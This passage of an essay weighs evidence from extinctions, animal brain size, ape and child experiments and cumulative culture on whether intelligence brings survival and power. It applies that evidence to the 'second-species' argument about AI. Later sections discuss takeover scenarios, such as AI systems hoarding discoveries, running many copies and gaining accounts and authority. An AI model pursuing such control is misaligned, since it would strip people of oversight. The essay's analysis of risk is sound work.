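The comparison with people is less fair than it looks, because "horseshoe crab" is the name of a whole group of species, nearly all of them extinct, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species. Palaeontologists usually estimate that a typical mammal species lasts around a million years, so 300,000 years is not a bad record for a species that is still alive. If we compare whole groups, people belong to the mammals, which have existed for more than 200 million years. Every living thing descends in an unbroken line from the earliest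 cells, so the age of a lineage depends partly on where biologists decide to change its name. According to *Reproductive Biology and Its Impact on Body Size*, large mammal species have lasted for shorter times in the fossil record than small ones, so other large mammals would be a better standard for people than bacteria.

Klotz also chose some of the longest-lived lineages on Earth. Suppose 10,000 lineages exist, and each has an even chance of dying out in any period of 50 million years. After 450 million years, or nine such periods, about 20 will be left. Those 20 will look robust, although they were no tougher than the rest. Klotz acknowledges this problem but replies that some lineages without general intelligence have lasted extremely long, while no lineage with it has. That is true, but only one lineage is known to have had general intelligence, and that lineage has not had it for long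 enough to match the others.

### What mass extinctions can test

Klotz treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. About 76 percent of species died out after an asteroid struck 66 million years ago. Animals did better if they were small, ate many kinds of food, needed little energy or could shelter in burrows or water. The mammals that survived were small insect-eaters with modest brains, and their descendants evolved larger brains only later. The extinction at the end of the Permian, 252 million years ago, was worse, killing about 81 percent of marine species and 70 percent of land vertebrates. Small, adaptable animals again did best. Klotz concludes that intelligence did not reliably predict survival.

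The studies he cites can't support that conclusion, because intelligence was not among the traits they tested. He acknowledges this, but still treats its absence from their findings as evidence that it didn't matter. Suppose researchers studied the survivors of a shipwreck and recorded everyone's age, sex and cabin, but not who could swim. Swimming would be missing from their list of things that helped only because they hadn't checked it. Some palaeontologists have suggested that brains did matter. *Whence the birds*, a review of bird evolution, notes that researchers have linked changes in birds' brains and senses to their survival of the asteroid's aftermath. That link is also a hypothesis, so the question remains open.

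Even a study that did measure brains would compare only animals that lacked general intelligence. It could show whether a somewhat cleverer reptile did better than a duller one, but not how a species that understood astronomy would have fared. When dust blocks the sun and plants stop growing, a large animal may have no good option, however well it thinks, like the man in the lion's cage. People have at least begun learning to deflect asteroids that could cause such a disaster. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid that threatened nobody and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Deflecting a big asteroid would be much harder, and Klotz is right that no species has yet used its intelligence to prevent its own extinction.

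### Larger brains in living birds and mammals

A better test compares many species that differ in intelligence and adjusts for their other differences. Biologists usually estimate intelligence from relative brain size, which is how large an animal's brain is for its body weight. The estimate is rough, but they can make it for hundreds of species.

In *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (2007), Sol, Székely and colleagues collected the yearly death rates of adult birds in 303 wild populations of 224 species, from the tropics to the polar regions. Species with relatively large brains had lower death rates. The researchers' statistical model allowed for the tendency of related species, and species in the same region, to have similar death rates. They estimated brain size from close relatives for 40 species, but leaving those species out made little difference. About half of all spruce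 grouse die in an average year, compared with about 10 percent of cockatoos, according to Harvard Gazette's *big brains better for birds* (2007). The study needed so many populations because species such as grouse and cockatoos differ in much besides their brains.

Minias and Podlaszczuk (2017), in *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds*, found a similar pattern in the maximum lifespans of 384 species. But a long life could itself favour a large brain by giving a bird more time to use what it learns, so neither study shows which came first.

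Møller and Erritzøe (2017), in *Brain size in birds is related to traffic accidents*, examined 3,521 birds of 251 species from a taxidermist's collection and found that those killed by traffic had relatively smaller brains than the rest. Their hearts, livers and lungs were no smaller, which counts against the idea that they were in poor condition. The birds people bring to taxidermists aren't a random sample, but the result fits the view that birds use their brains to learn how cars behave.

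In mammals, larger brains are indirectly linked to a higher risk of extinction. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, compared 474 living species using the Red List, which ranks their risk of extinction from "least concern" to "critically endangered". They used path analysis, a method for testing chains of influence, to separate any direct effect of brain size from effects that work through breeding. Mammals with large brains for their size had longer pregnancies and weaned their young later, and both traits were associated with a higher risk. Brain size had no detectable direct effect on that risk in the full sample. Among primates, however, larger-brained species were at greater risk even after the researchers allowed for slow breeding and low population density.

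Large brains slow breeding because they use so much energy. An adult human's brain is about 2 percent of body weight but uses nearly 20 percent of the body's energy. Guppies bred for larger brains had 19 percent fewer offspring than guppies bred for smaller ones. A mammal mother supplies most of the energy for her young's brains through pregnancy and milk. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues suggest that many birds avoid this problem because the mother has help feeding the chicks. This may explain why researchers have not found that large brains make birds more likely to go extinct.

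### How a trait can help individuals and burden a species

In an invented example, 60 percent of the animals in species A survive each year, so the average animal lives about 2.5 years. Species B has larger brains, and 90 percent of its animals survive each year, so the average animal lives about 10 years. When food is plentiful, every 100 animals raise 80 young a year in species A and 15 in species B. Without hunting, A would therefore grow by 40 percent a year (0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4) and B by 5 percent (0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05).

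Hunters then arrive and kill a tenth of each population every year. Species A still grows, because 1.4 × 0.9 = 1.26, but species B shrinks by more than 5 percent a year, because 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945. Any single animal would still be better off with the larger brain, but the species is worse off because it can't replace its losses.

Natural selection can produce this result because it mostly favours traits that help individuals leave descendants, and it can't prepare a species for hunters who have not arrived yet. Parrots may be a real example. *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* reports that parrots with relatively large brains live longer, but that long-lived species are more likely to be in danger of extinction.

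Large brains may also help protect a population. *Slowly but Surely*, a study of primates, found that the young of larger-brained species were more likely to survive to adulthood, which partly makes up for their slow breeding. It also cites evidence that larger-brained primates and birds have more stable populations, which should lower their risk of extinction. A large-brained, slow-breeding population might therefore cope well with an occasional drought but still collapse under steady hunting.

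### Why studies of extinct mammals find the opposite

When biologists include the large mammals that died out since the last ice age began, large brains look like an advantage. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 50 extinct species with 291 living ones. Brains don't fossilize, so the researchers used the volume inside the skull. The living species had brains 83 percent larger than extinct species of the same body size. The difference fell to 53 percent when the researchers allowed for the broad group each species belonged to, such as carnivores or primates, and to 14 percent when they allowed for the whole family tree.

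The size of that fall means that much of the 83 percent comes from entire groups with small brains, such as the giant sloths and the armadillo-like glyptodonts, which lost nearly all their large members. Many of these animals lived in South America and Australia, so their inexperience with human hunters may explain some of what looks like an effect of brain size. Body size was also a much better predictor than brain size. Adding brain size improved the predictions, but raised the proportion of variation explained only from 81 to 84 percent.

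Schowanek, Sheil and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of extinction risk in large tropical forest mammals*, reached a similar result with 210 species that lived at some time in the last 130,000 years. Species with relatively small brains were more likely to have died out, and allowing for how closely the species were related made little difference. When the researchers excluded globally extinct species from their analysis of survival in each region, brain size no longer predicted survival. They note that studies of living species alone have found large brains to be a risk, while studies that include extinct species have found the opposite.

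Both findings can be correct, because past extinctions changed which species are left to study. Suppose 100 large-brained and 100 small-brained species existed when people arrived, and 20 of the large-brained and 60 of the small-brained species then died out, mostly those least able to cope. Of the survivors, 24 of the 80 large-brained species and 8 of the 40 small-brained ones are now in danger. A biologist who studied only living animals would find large-brained species more often in danger, at 30 percent compared with 20 percent. But over the whole period, 68 small-brained species have died out or come into danger, compared with 44 large-brained ones.

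The dangers have also changed. A clever animal might learn to keep away from people with spears, but this helps less against a rifle that kills from 200 metres, and slow breeding then leaves little margin for losses. The modern data partly fit this explanation. Among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found that longer pregnancies and later weaning were associated with greater risk. They found no such link in 40 species affected by habitat loss but not exploitation, though a study of so few species could easily miss one.

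Extinct birds add little evidence either way. Lemoine, Sayol and Faurby (2026), in *Shared traits underlie prehistoric bird extinctions on continents and islands*, compared 426 extinct species with 10,165 others. They report that the main predictors of extinction were a large body, a diet of carrion, living where many large animals had died out and, on islands, being unable to fly. They also tested brain size, which was not among the main predictors. But they had brain measurements for only about 4 percent of the extinct species and estimated the rest from close relatives, so they could easily have missed an effect.

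The mammal studies suggest that intelligence sometimes protects a species, but not always. They concern modest differences between animals that all lack general intelligence, so they are weak evidence about what general intelligence does for people.

### Whether only intelligent species endanger themselves

Klotz claims that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the survival of the species that has it. People took about 290,000 years to develop farming and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. They may also be able to engineer a pandemic. He thinks this danger is inherent in general intelligence, because the reasoning that lets a species change the world also lets it cause changes it can't predict or control.

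A species without any intelligence could destroy itself through what biologists call evolutionary suicide, in which natural selection favours a trait that helps each individual against its rivals but makes the whole population unable to survive. Suppose each plant in a meadow leaves one surviving offspring on average, which keeps the population steady. Then a taller mutant appears, whose long stem uses energy that would have gone into seeds. This cuts its number of offspring by a fifth, but taking its neighbours' light raises the number by half. It leaves 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 offspring, so its descendants take over the meadow. Once every plant is tall, none gains from shading the others, so each leaves only 0.8 offspring and the population shrinks by a fifth every generation.

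Real plants might recover as the meadow thinned and light became plentiful again. The models that end in extinction usually include something that makes small populations do worse, such as flowers growing too far apart for bees to pollinate them. Confirmed cases in nature are rare, partly because a species that died out this way would leave little evidence of the cause.

Populations that ruin their own surroundings are easier to observe. One soil bacterium, grown in the laboratory, makes its surroundings so acidic that the entire population dies. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, where no predators hunted them. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had stripped the island of most of the lichen they ate in winter. After one severe winter only 42 were left, and the herd later died out.

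These cases refute the claim that only intelligent species endanger themselves, but not the narrower claim that only intelligent species endanger themselves everywhere at once. The reindeer destroyed one herd on one island, and the species survived elsewhere. A nuclear war or an engineered virus could affect people on every continent at once. Among organisms without intelligence, cyanobacteria, Klotz's oldest example of a successful lineage, may have come closest to danger on that scale. They filled the air with oxygen more than 2 billion years ago, and some geologists think this destroyed the methane that had kept the planet warm and brought on an extreme ice age, which the cyanobacteria survived.

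Small risks of extinction matter a great deal over long periods. A species with a 1 percent chance of extinction each century has about a 37 percent chance of lasting another 10,000 years, and almost no chance of lasting a million. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its average risk would have to be about 1 in 14,000 per century. Nobody knows the risk for humans. Our species has survived volcanoes and droughts for 300,000 years, but that is poor evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons, which have existed for about eighty years.

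Klotz goes further and calls self-made danger a "rapid and predictable" consequence of general intelligence. One species is too little evidence to show that a consequence is predictable, especially when that species has not gone extinct. He adds that the apparent absence of alien civilizations would make sense if intelligent species tended to destroy themselves, but he admits this is speculative.

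### Whether a well-aligned AI would inherit the danger

Many people who worry about AI fear that its goals will conflict with what people want, a problem called misalignment. Klotz argues that solving this problem would not be enough. He thinks even a well-aligned AI with general intelligence would inherit the human tendency to create threats to survival, because it could still change the world faster than it could foresee the results.

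Good intentions don't guarantee safety. Around 1930, chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons as a safe replacement for the poisonous gases in refrigerators, but the new gases destroyed ozone in the layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. Chemists discovered the damage in the 1970s, governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. Whether more intelligence would make people safer depends on which grows faster, the ability to cause such problems or the ability to find them in time. Klotz thinks the historical record shows that threats appear faster than protection against them. That may be true of nuclear weapons, but he doesn't show that it must be true of every intelligent agent. A well-aligned AI might also refuse to carry out a project whose effects it couldn't predict.

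He answers that anyone who expects AI to have the benefits of intelligence without the dangers has to explain how to separate them, and that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to build it. Given the stakes, that seems a reasonable rule for deciding whether to go ahead, but it is not evidence that an AI would inherit the dangers. The findings about mammals aren't evidence of that either, because large-brained mammals are vulnerable due to long pregnancies and late weaning, while people can copy a computer program in minutes.

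Klotz's argument weakens the common assumption that a more intelligent species is a more secure one. It has much less force against the second-species argument, which is about control. People control far more than horseshoe crabs do, even though horseshoe crabs have existed for hundreds of millions of years longer. If people destroyed themselves next century, gorillas would still have been at their mercy until then. Likewise, if an AI took control from people and destroyed itself soon afterwards, people would still have lost control to it.

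## Experiments with apes, children and groups: individual intelligence or shared culture

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived some 6 million years ago. Human brains are now about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and people decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. One explanation is that this power comes mainly from each person's own thinking, because a bigger brain does everything better and lets people remember more, learn faster and plan further ahead. Another is that it comes mainly from what people learn from each other. Humans are unusually good at this kind of learning, which lets them build up cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that grow over generations beyond what any one person could invent.

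### The same tests for apes and toddlers

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tried to separate these explanations by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward after it changed places. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution an experimenter had demonstrated.

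The children were too young to have started school or learned to read. If a bigger brain improves thinking in general, they should have beaten the apes by about as much on physical tasks as on social ones. If people are special mainly in how they learn from each other, the children should have led only on the social tasks. The scores, as percentages of correct responses, included these:

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
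|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to get a reward out of reach | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Pointing to the right cup | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The averages fit the social explanation very well, but they depend heavily on two tasks. Without the copying task, the children's lead over chimpanzees on the social scales falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The tie on physical tasks depends largely on the stick task, which each participant tried only once. On the other three tasks about cause and effect, the children beat the chimpanzees by an average of 16 points. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a broader ability to understand hidden causes, including other people's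 intentions. That would bring the result closer to the general explanation they argued against.

The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average. A ten-year-old child would presumably beat them on nearly everything, but testing toddlers can't show whether that would be because of eight more years of learning from other people or eight more years of growth in a larger brain.

De Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, objected that a human ran every test, so only the children were tested by their own species. The children also had a parent beside them and heard spoken instructions, while the apes were alone and confined. Herrmann and colleagues replied that most of these differences would affect physical tasks as much as social ones, so they couldn't explain why the children did better on only the social ones. They also found that the children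 were shyer than the apes with strangers and new objects. The reply is mostly convincing, though spoken instructions may help more with copying a person than with following a cup. Herrmann and colleagues added that apes are skilled social learners who often prefer to solve a problem in their own way. If so, the chimpanzees' 10 percent score for copying partly reflects their preferences and understates what they can learn.

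Upbringing is harder to rule out. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, criticise comparisons between Western children and captive apes with no experience of Western ways of interacting. Tomasello and Call (2008) had already defended such comparisons, arguing that captive apes show no sign of having fewer skills than wild ones and that apes raised by humans may have more. But if a human upbringing improves an ape's abilities, upbringing matters. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, add that many captive apes lost their mothers when young, and that nobody knows how long the effects last. They warn against treating the scores of traumatised or deprived apes as the most that apes can do.

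The tests may also be too crude to detect differences in general intelligence. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same battery to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. If the battery can't distinguish chimpanzees from macaques or ravens, then similar scores for chimpanzees and toddlers on its physical tasks don't show that the two think equally well about the physical world.

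### A puzzle box with three stages

Testing individuals can't show whether a group builds on its members' discoveries. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a box with three stages, each building on the one before. Sliding a door gave a small reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide to the best. The rewards were carrot, apple and then grapes for the animals, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

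In four groups containing 33 chimpanzees, only one animal reached the third stage in 30 hours, and four more reached the second. Four other groups each included a female trained to complete all three stages, but this made little difference. Two capuchins reached the second stage in 53 hours, and none reached the third. Among 35 children aged three and four, 15 reached the third stage within two and a half hours.

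The children treated the box as a shared task. The researchers counted 23 occasions when one child told another what to do, and 215 when a child gave away a sticker. They saw neither teaching nor voluntary gifts among the animals. All 15 children who reached the third stage had received teaching or gifts or had mostly copied others. Seven of the eight who solved nothing had received no teaching or gifts and had not mostly copied others.

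Dean and colleagues conclude that teaching, imitation and generosity probably caused the children's success. They point out that a clever child might copy more, but cleverness wouldn't explain why other children taught her or gave her stickers. Having a good solver in the group could explain this, because a child in such a group would see more solutions, hear more advice and receive more stickers, even if only some of these helped her. With only eight groups of children, that explanation is hard to rule out.

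*Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* raises a different objection, that nobody tested how far a child could get alone. Many four-year-olds might be able to solve a box with a button and a dial by themselves, in which case the groups didn't accumulate anything that individuals couldn't invent. The comparison still shows a large difference between the species, but that difference may partly reflect the children's experience with buttons and dials.

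Adults can improve a technique in some ways without teaching or imitation. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, asked people to make baskets that would carry as much rice as possible. Each person learned from earlier members of a chain, through teaching or imitation in some chains and only by examining finished baskets in others. Chains with teaching made sturdier baskets, but the amount of rice carried increased just as much in chains where people saw only the baskets. However, the participants already knew a lot about baskets and string from their own culture.

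### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

In *The Cognitive Niche*, Pinker (2010) argues that people succeed by reasoning about cause and effect. Plants and animals mostly improve their defences by evolving over many generations, but a person can think of a way round them in an afternoon, such as digging a pit trap or cooking the poison out of a root. He also gives culture an important part, and thinks intelligence, language and cooperation evolved together because people can share an idea without losing it, which makes ideas more useful.

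Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that culture matters more than individual intelligence. They accept that people may be more intelligent than other animals, but say nobody is "nearly smart enough" to work out alone how to survive in even one habitat. Even the simplest foraging societies depend on many tools and a detailed knowledge of local plants and animals, which people mostly learn from others.

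Explorers provide a rough test. In 1845 Sir John Franklin led a well-equipped expedition into the Arctic to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the ships for two winters and all 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy, according to Boyd, in *Culture*. The Central Inuit had been raising children there for at least 700 years. Nobody has suggested that the sailors were less intelligent than the Inuit, but they didn't know how to hunt seals through the ice or sew the right clothes. The comparison is not quite fair, since the Inuit lived in small, scattered groups and the land might not have fed 129 people in one place even if they had known how to hunt.

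The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in central Australia in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate, but grew weaker and died. One explanation is that they skipped steps in preparing it and left in an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Their companion John King survived because he went to live with the Yandruwandha, who already knew how to get food there and fed him until a rescue party arrived.

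These cases show that intelligent adults often can't replace a culture's knowledge within a year or two, even when their lives depend on it. But they don't show how the Inuit and the Yandruwandha acquired that knowledge. Pinker could reply that many people reasoned it out step by step over many generations.

### A wheel that improved without better understanding

*Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this reasoning is needed. The researchers gave people a wheel with a sliding weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. Putting the weights near the axle makes the wheel easier to spin, and setting them slightly off balance in the right direction helps it start. Each person in a chain of five had five attempts, and the next person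 saw the last two designs and their speeds.

The wheels became faster along the chains. But people at the end of the chains were no better than those at the start at judging which of two wheels would be faster. In other chains, people could also write a theory for the next person. This didn't make the wheels improve any faster, because most theories covered only one of the two effects. People who inherited such a theory tried fewer kinds of design and understood the other effect less well.

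This is good evidence that a group can improve a tool without anyone in it understanding why the changes work. However, Osiurak and colleagues (2021) partly repeated the experiment and found that understanding did increase as the wheels improved, so the result may depend on how researchers measure understanding. The wheel was also easy to improve by trial and error, because people could see within seconds whether a change had helped. A farmer who changes how she stores grain may wait a year and still be unable to tell whether the method or the weather made the difference. As with the hunters at the waterholes, reasoning is most useful when attempts are few, so a society that has centuries to try things needs less of it from each member.

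### Population size and the loss of technique

If people keep techniques alive by copying each other, a group might lose some of them without becoming less intelligent. Henrich (2004) argued in *Demography and cultural evolution* that this had happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had one of the simplest sets of tools ever recorded. They made no bone tools and ate little or no fish, though bones in older layers of earth show that their ancestors had done both.

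Henrich explained this with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or experiment. From one generation to the next, the group's average skill changes by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of people, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much copies vary. More people means more chances of an unusually good copy, which the next generation can then imitate. Setting Δz to zero gives the smallest population that can maintain the skill:

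N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Maintaining a skill takes about 620 people if α is 7 times β, and about 4,550 if α is 9 times β. Henrich put the Tasmanian population at about 4,000, so on these figures Tasmanians would keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one, even if their ancestors had been experts at both.

*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compares the fishing tools of ten island societies. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds, while Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds. But the Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people and only 19 kinds, while Yap had fewer than 5,000 people and 43 kinds. Contact with other islands may explain part of these exceptions, but ten societies are too few to separate its effect from that of population size with much confidence.

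Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that models like Henrich's produce an effect of population size only under implausible conditions. The models require learners to recognize and copy the most skilled person, but many people learn from their parents. They also think the archaeological and historical evidence conflicts with the models' predictions. The Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because seals and shellfish gave them a better return, which would make it a sensible choice rather than a loss of skill. Henrich and others have defended the models, and the dispute is not settled.

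The link between population size and technology is therefore uncertain. Whether or not it holds, the Tasmanian record shows that people's tools changed a lot over a few thousand years, with no sign that their mental abilities changed.

### What animals can learn but not invent

Two experiments in 2024 showed that animals other than humans can learn techniques from each other that they could not invent alone. Researchers used to think that only humans did this. Van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees in Zambia, 66 animals in all, a box that released peanuts if they fetched a ball, pulled open a drawer, held it open and put the ball in. None of them worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned from them over the next three months.

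Bridges and colleagues ran a similar experiment with bumblebees. To open a box and reach sugar water, the bees had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one. No bee that started without help solved the problem in up to 24 days. To train demonstrators, the researchers had to add a temporary reward for the first step. Of 15 bees that then spent time with a demonstrator, 5 learned to open the box, though they never got a reward for the first step.

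These results refute the claim that only humans can learn more from others than they can discover alone. They don't show that chimpanzees or bees accumulate techniques in the wild, because people devised the techniques used in the experiments. A full test would require an animal to improve what it had learned and pass the improvement on.

The primatologist Christophe Boesch argued that wild chimpanzees built up their techniques for nut-cracking and honey extraction over generations. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* treats this as a serious possibility, but notes that he inferred the history from differences between groups rather than observing it. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* provides some evidence against his view. Young children were given games based on 12 kinds of ape tool use, and they often worked out the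 techniques for themselves. If a child can invent a technique in a few minutes, a chimpanzee may be able to invent it without building on the work of earlier generations, although children may simply be better inventors.

Morgan and Feldman (2024) suggest a better way to distinguish human culture from animal culture. They argue that many animals have cultures that accumulate a little, while human culture is open-ended, with no obvious point at which improvements stop. This view fits the new experiments and still leaves a very large difference between humans and other animals.

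### Does culture replace intelligence as the explanation?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) uses the importance of culture to criticize the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across an ocean. Bob's power comes from the discoveries of many other people and from trade, banks and instant messages, which help strangers coordinate. Grace concludes that humans "without their culture are much like other animals", so we shouldn't expect a machine to win control merely by being more intelligent than one person.

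One reply is that culture itself requires certain mental abilities. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home like a child, and after years of training she could say about four words. Chimpanzees have poor control over their voices, and some apes have since learned many signs or symbols, but no ape raised among people has acquired anything like an ordinary child's share of human culture. Alice's baby would have if he had grown up in Bob's town. People therefore need both an unusual mind and a culture, so asking how much of human dominance each explains is misleading, like asking whether a field's length or width contributes more to its area.

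Individual intelligence and shared culture also shaped each other. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, describe the ape from which humans evolved as already highly intelligent and moderately dependent on culture. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that advanced human thinking evolved largely as a result of cumulative culture, because people who were better at passing on techniques were more successful. Orangutans may show the same process on a smaller scale. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, found that Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than Bornean ones when both lived in zoos. This is weak evidence, because two species can differ for many reasons.

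The second-species argument's premise that human intelligence caused human dominance is too simple. More accurately, humans became dominant because certain mental abilities let groups of them build up and use shared knowledge. Applying the argument to AI therefore requires comparing groups of AI systems with human society, which is much more informative than comparing one machine with one person.

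### Whether AI systems can inherit and share knowledge

Grace accepts that much of human knowledge is already in text that AI systems can learn from, and guesses that advanced systems will be better than people at absorbing it and at coordinating. She adds that some knowledge is not written down. People learn habits by living with others, and whoever owns a factory benefits from its builders' knowledge without having to understand it. She thinks AI systems could probably get much of this too, if people let them take part in society as people do.

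That condition is important because Bob's power also depends on his rights and his place in society. He can own property, sign a contract and sue his landlord. An AI system that knew everything Bob knows would have much less power if nobody let it have money or make decisions. We should therefore expect access to matter as well as intelligence, but limits on access protect people only while people control them. Companies that want an AI system to do useful work have a reason to give it accounts, tools and authority.

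Grace also argues that a machine twice as clever as any person wouldn't have technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding makes a related point with an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. For decades, Intel's engineers used its chips to design better ones, yet the company's growth slowed. Naam considers such combinations of people and computers already more intelligent than any individual human.

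These are strong arguments against the idea that one slightly superhuman program could quickly overpower the world. They are weaker against the idea that a very large number of programs could do it by working together for years, which Grace says her argument does not rule out. A company can run as many copies of a program as its computers allow, whereas there was only one von Neumann. As Vinding emphasizes, the copies would still have to wait for experiments and factories, though people have to wait for them too.

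Copying also changes Henrich's calculation. People lose skills because learners usually fall short of their teachers, but a copied program has all the skills of the original. If α is zero, N* is less than one, so a single copy is enough to preserve a skill. However, copying preserves only what is stored in the program. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) argues that what AI agents learn while working still doesn't build up well across systems and generations. An agent can keep new information in its context window, the text it can work with at one time, but loses it when the session ends. An agent that spends all day learning how a factory works may have to start again the next morning unless someone saved its notes in a usable form.

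Some experiments suggest that this is not a permanent limit. In *GlossoGen* (2026), groups of AI agents developed new languages and passed some of them on to new agents, including agents that could not have constructed the languages alone. The new agents resemble the chimpanzees that learned to use the ball and drawer, except that here the invention also came from agents. *GlossoGen* concludes that current systems have the foundations for cumulative culture. The experiment is better evidence of transmission than of open-ended growth, and a language that agents invent for a set task is much simpler than a technology that has to work in the world.

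Even very fast accumulation wouldn't automatically give AI systems control. Grace expects most of them to sell their work or have their owners sell it, so their discoveries would join the stock of knowledge that everyone uses. People would then share the benefits, as they do when a drug company's patent expires. People would be in a much weaker position if AI systems kept important discoveries to themselves, or if using them required abilities that people lacked, just as a chimpanzee that finds a rifle can't make ammunition for it.

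### Elephants, chimpanzees and the threshold

This work on culture helps in assessing the objection that elephants don't rule moths and chimpanzees have never ruled mice. Chimpanzees and their prey are a better test than elephants and moths, which hardly ever want the same thing. At Ngogo in Uganda, a large community of chimpanzees hunted red colobus monkeys so heavily that sightings of the monkeys fell by almost nine-tenths in about thirty years. The chimpanzees clearly had some power over the monkeys, so the objection holds only as a point about how far such power extends. They relied on strength, numbers and teamwork, couldn't farm or protect the monkeys, and didn't extend their methods to other species on other continents.

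The usual reply is that dominance appears only past a threshold. Cumulative culture is one possible explanation. Suppose that for every 100 techniques a group has, its members invent 5 more each generation but lose 10 because nobody learns them properly. The stock shrinks by 5 percent a generation until only simple techniques that individuals can easily reinvent are left. Another group invents techniques at the same rate but loses only 3 in every 100. Its stock grows by 2 percent a generation, and after 500 generations it is about 20,000 times as large. The second group is only slightly better at passing on techniques, but that is enough for it to develop farms and rifles while the first group still uses sticks.

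This would explain why chimpanzees gain so little from being cleverer than mice. Both species are below the threshold, so their techniques disappear as fast as they arise. The model also implies that machines wouldn't need to cross a further threshold to dominate people, a question usually left open. If AI systems started with the same stock of techniques as people, kept their discoveries to themselves and increased the stock by 4 percent a generation, they would have about twice as much as people after 18 generations. People would have added very little by then, because a generation of AI systems lasts months, while a human one lasts decades. This gap would not open if the AI systems shared all their discoveries and people could use them.

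But the threshold follows from an assumption built into the model, that more techniques lead to proportionally more inventions. To show that the threshold is real, we would need evidence that technique stayed at a low level while mental abilities rose, and then took off. Comparing living species can't provide this, because only humans have taken off. Fossils and tools help somewhat. Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make stone tools over the last 3.3 million years. Until about 600,000 years ago, the sequences were no longer than ones that apes or untrained people could manage, and then they became clearly longer. Our ancestors' brains had been growing for more than a million years before that. This fits a threshold, but stone survives far better than wood, fibre or spoken knowledge, so earlier growth in technique may have left no trace.

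Experiments with groups of AI agents could test the idea more directly, because researchers can change one ability at a time, which they cannot do with apes. *TerraLingua* (2026) placed agents in a simulated world where they could leave artifacts for others to find. In some conditions the agents built on each other's work and set up rules to govern themselves, while in others their societies collapsed or stopped developing. Greater intelligence was not enough by itself, as the outcome also depended on environmental pressure, limits on the agents' thinking and whether they shared artifacts. This supports the view that accumulation needs several conditions at once. To find a threshold, researchers would have to hold those conditions fixed, raise the agents' abilities in small steps, and see whether accumulation starts suddenly or increases smoothly.

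## Studies of people: do the most intelligent gain the most power

Humans and chimpanzees differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of intelligence. Comparing two people who grew up in the same town isolates it better, because they have the same kind of hands, speak the same language and can use the same techniques. If intelligence brings power, the more intelligent of the two should more often end up in charge.

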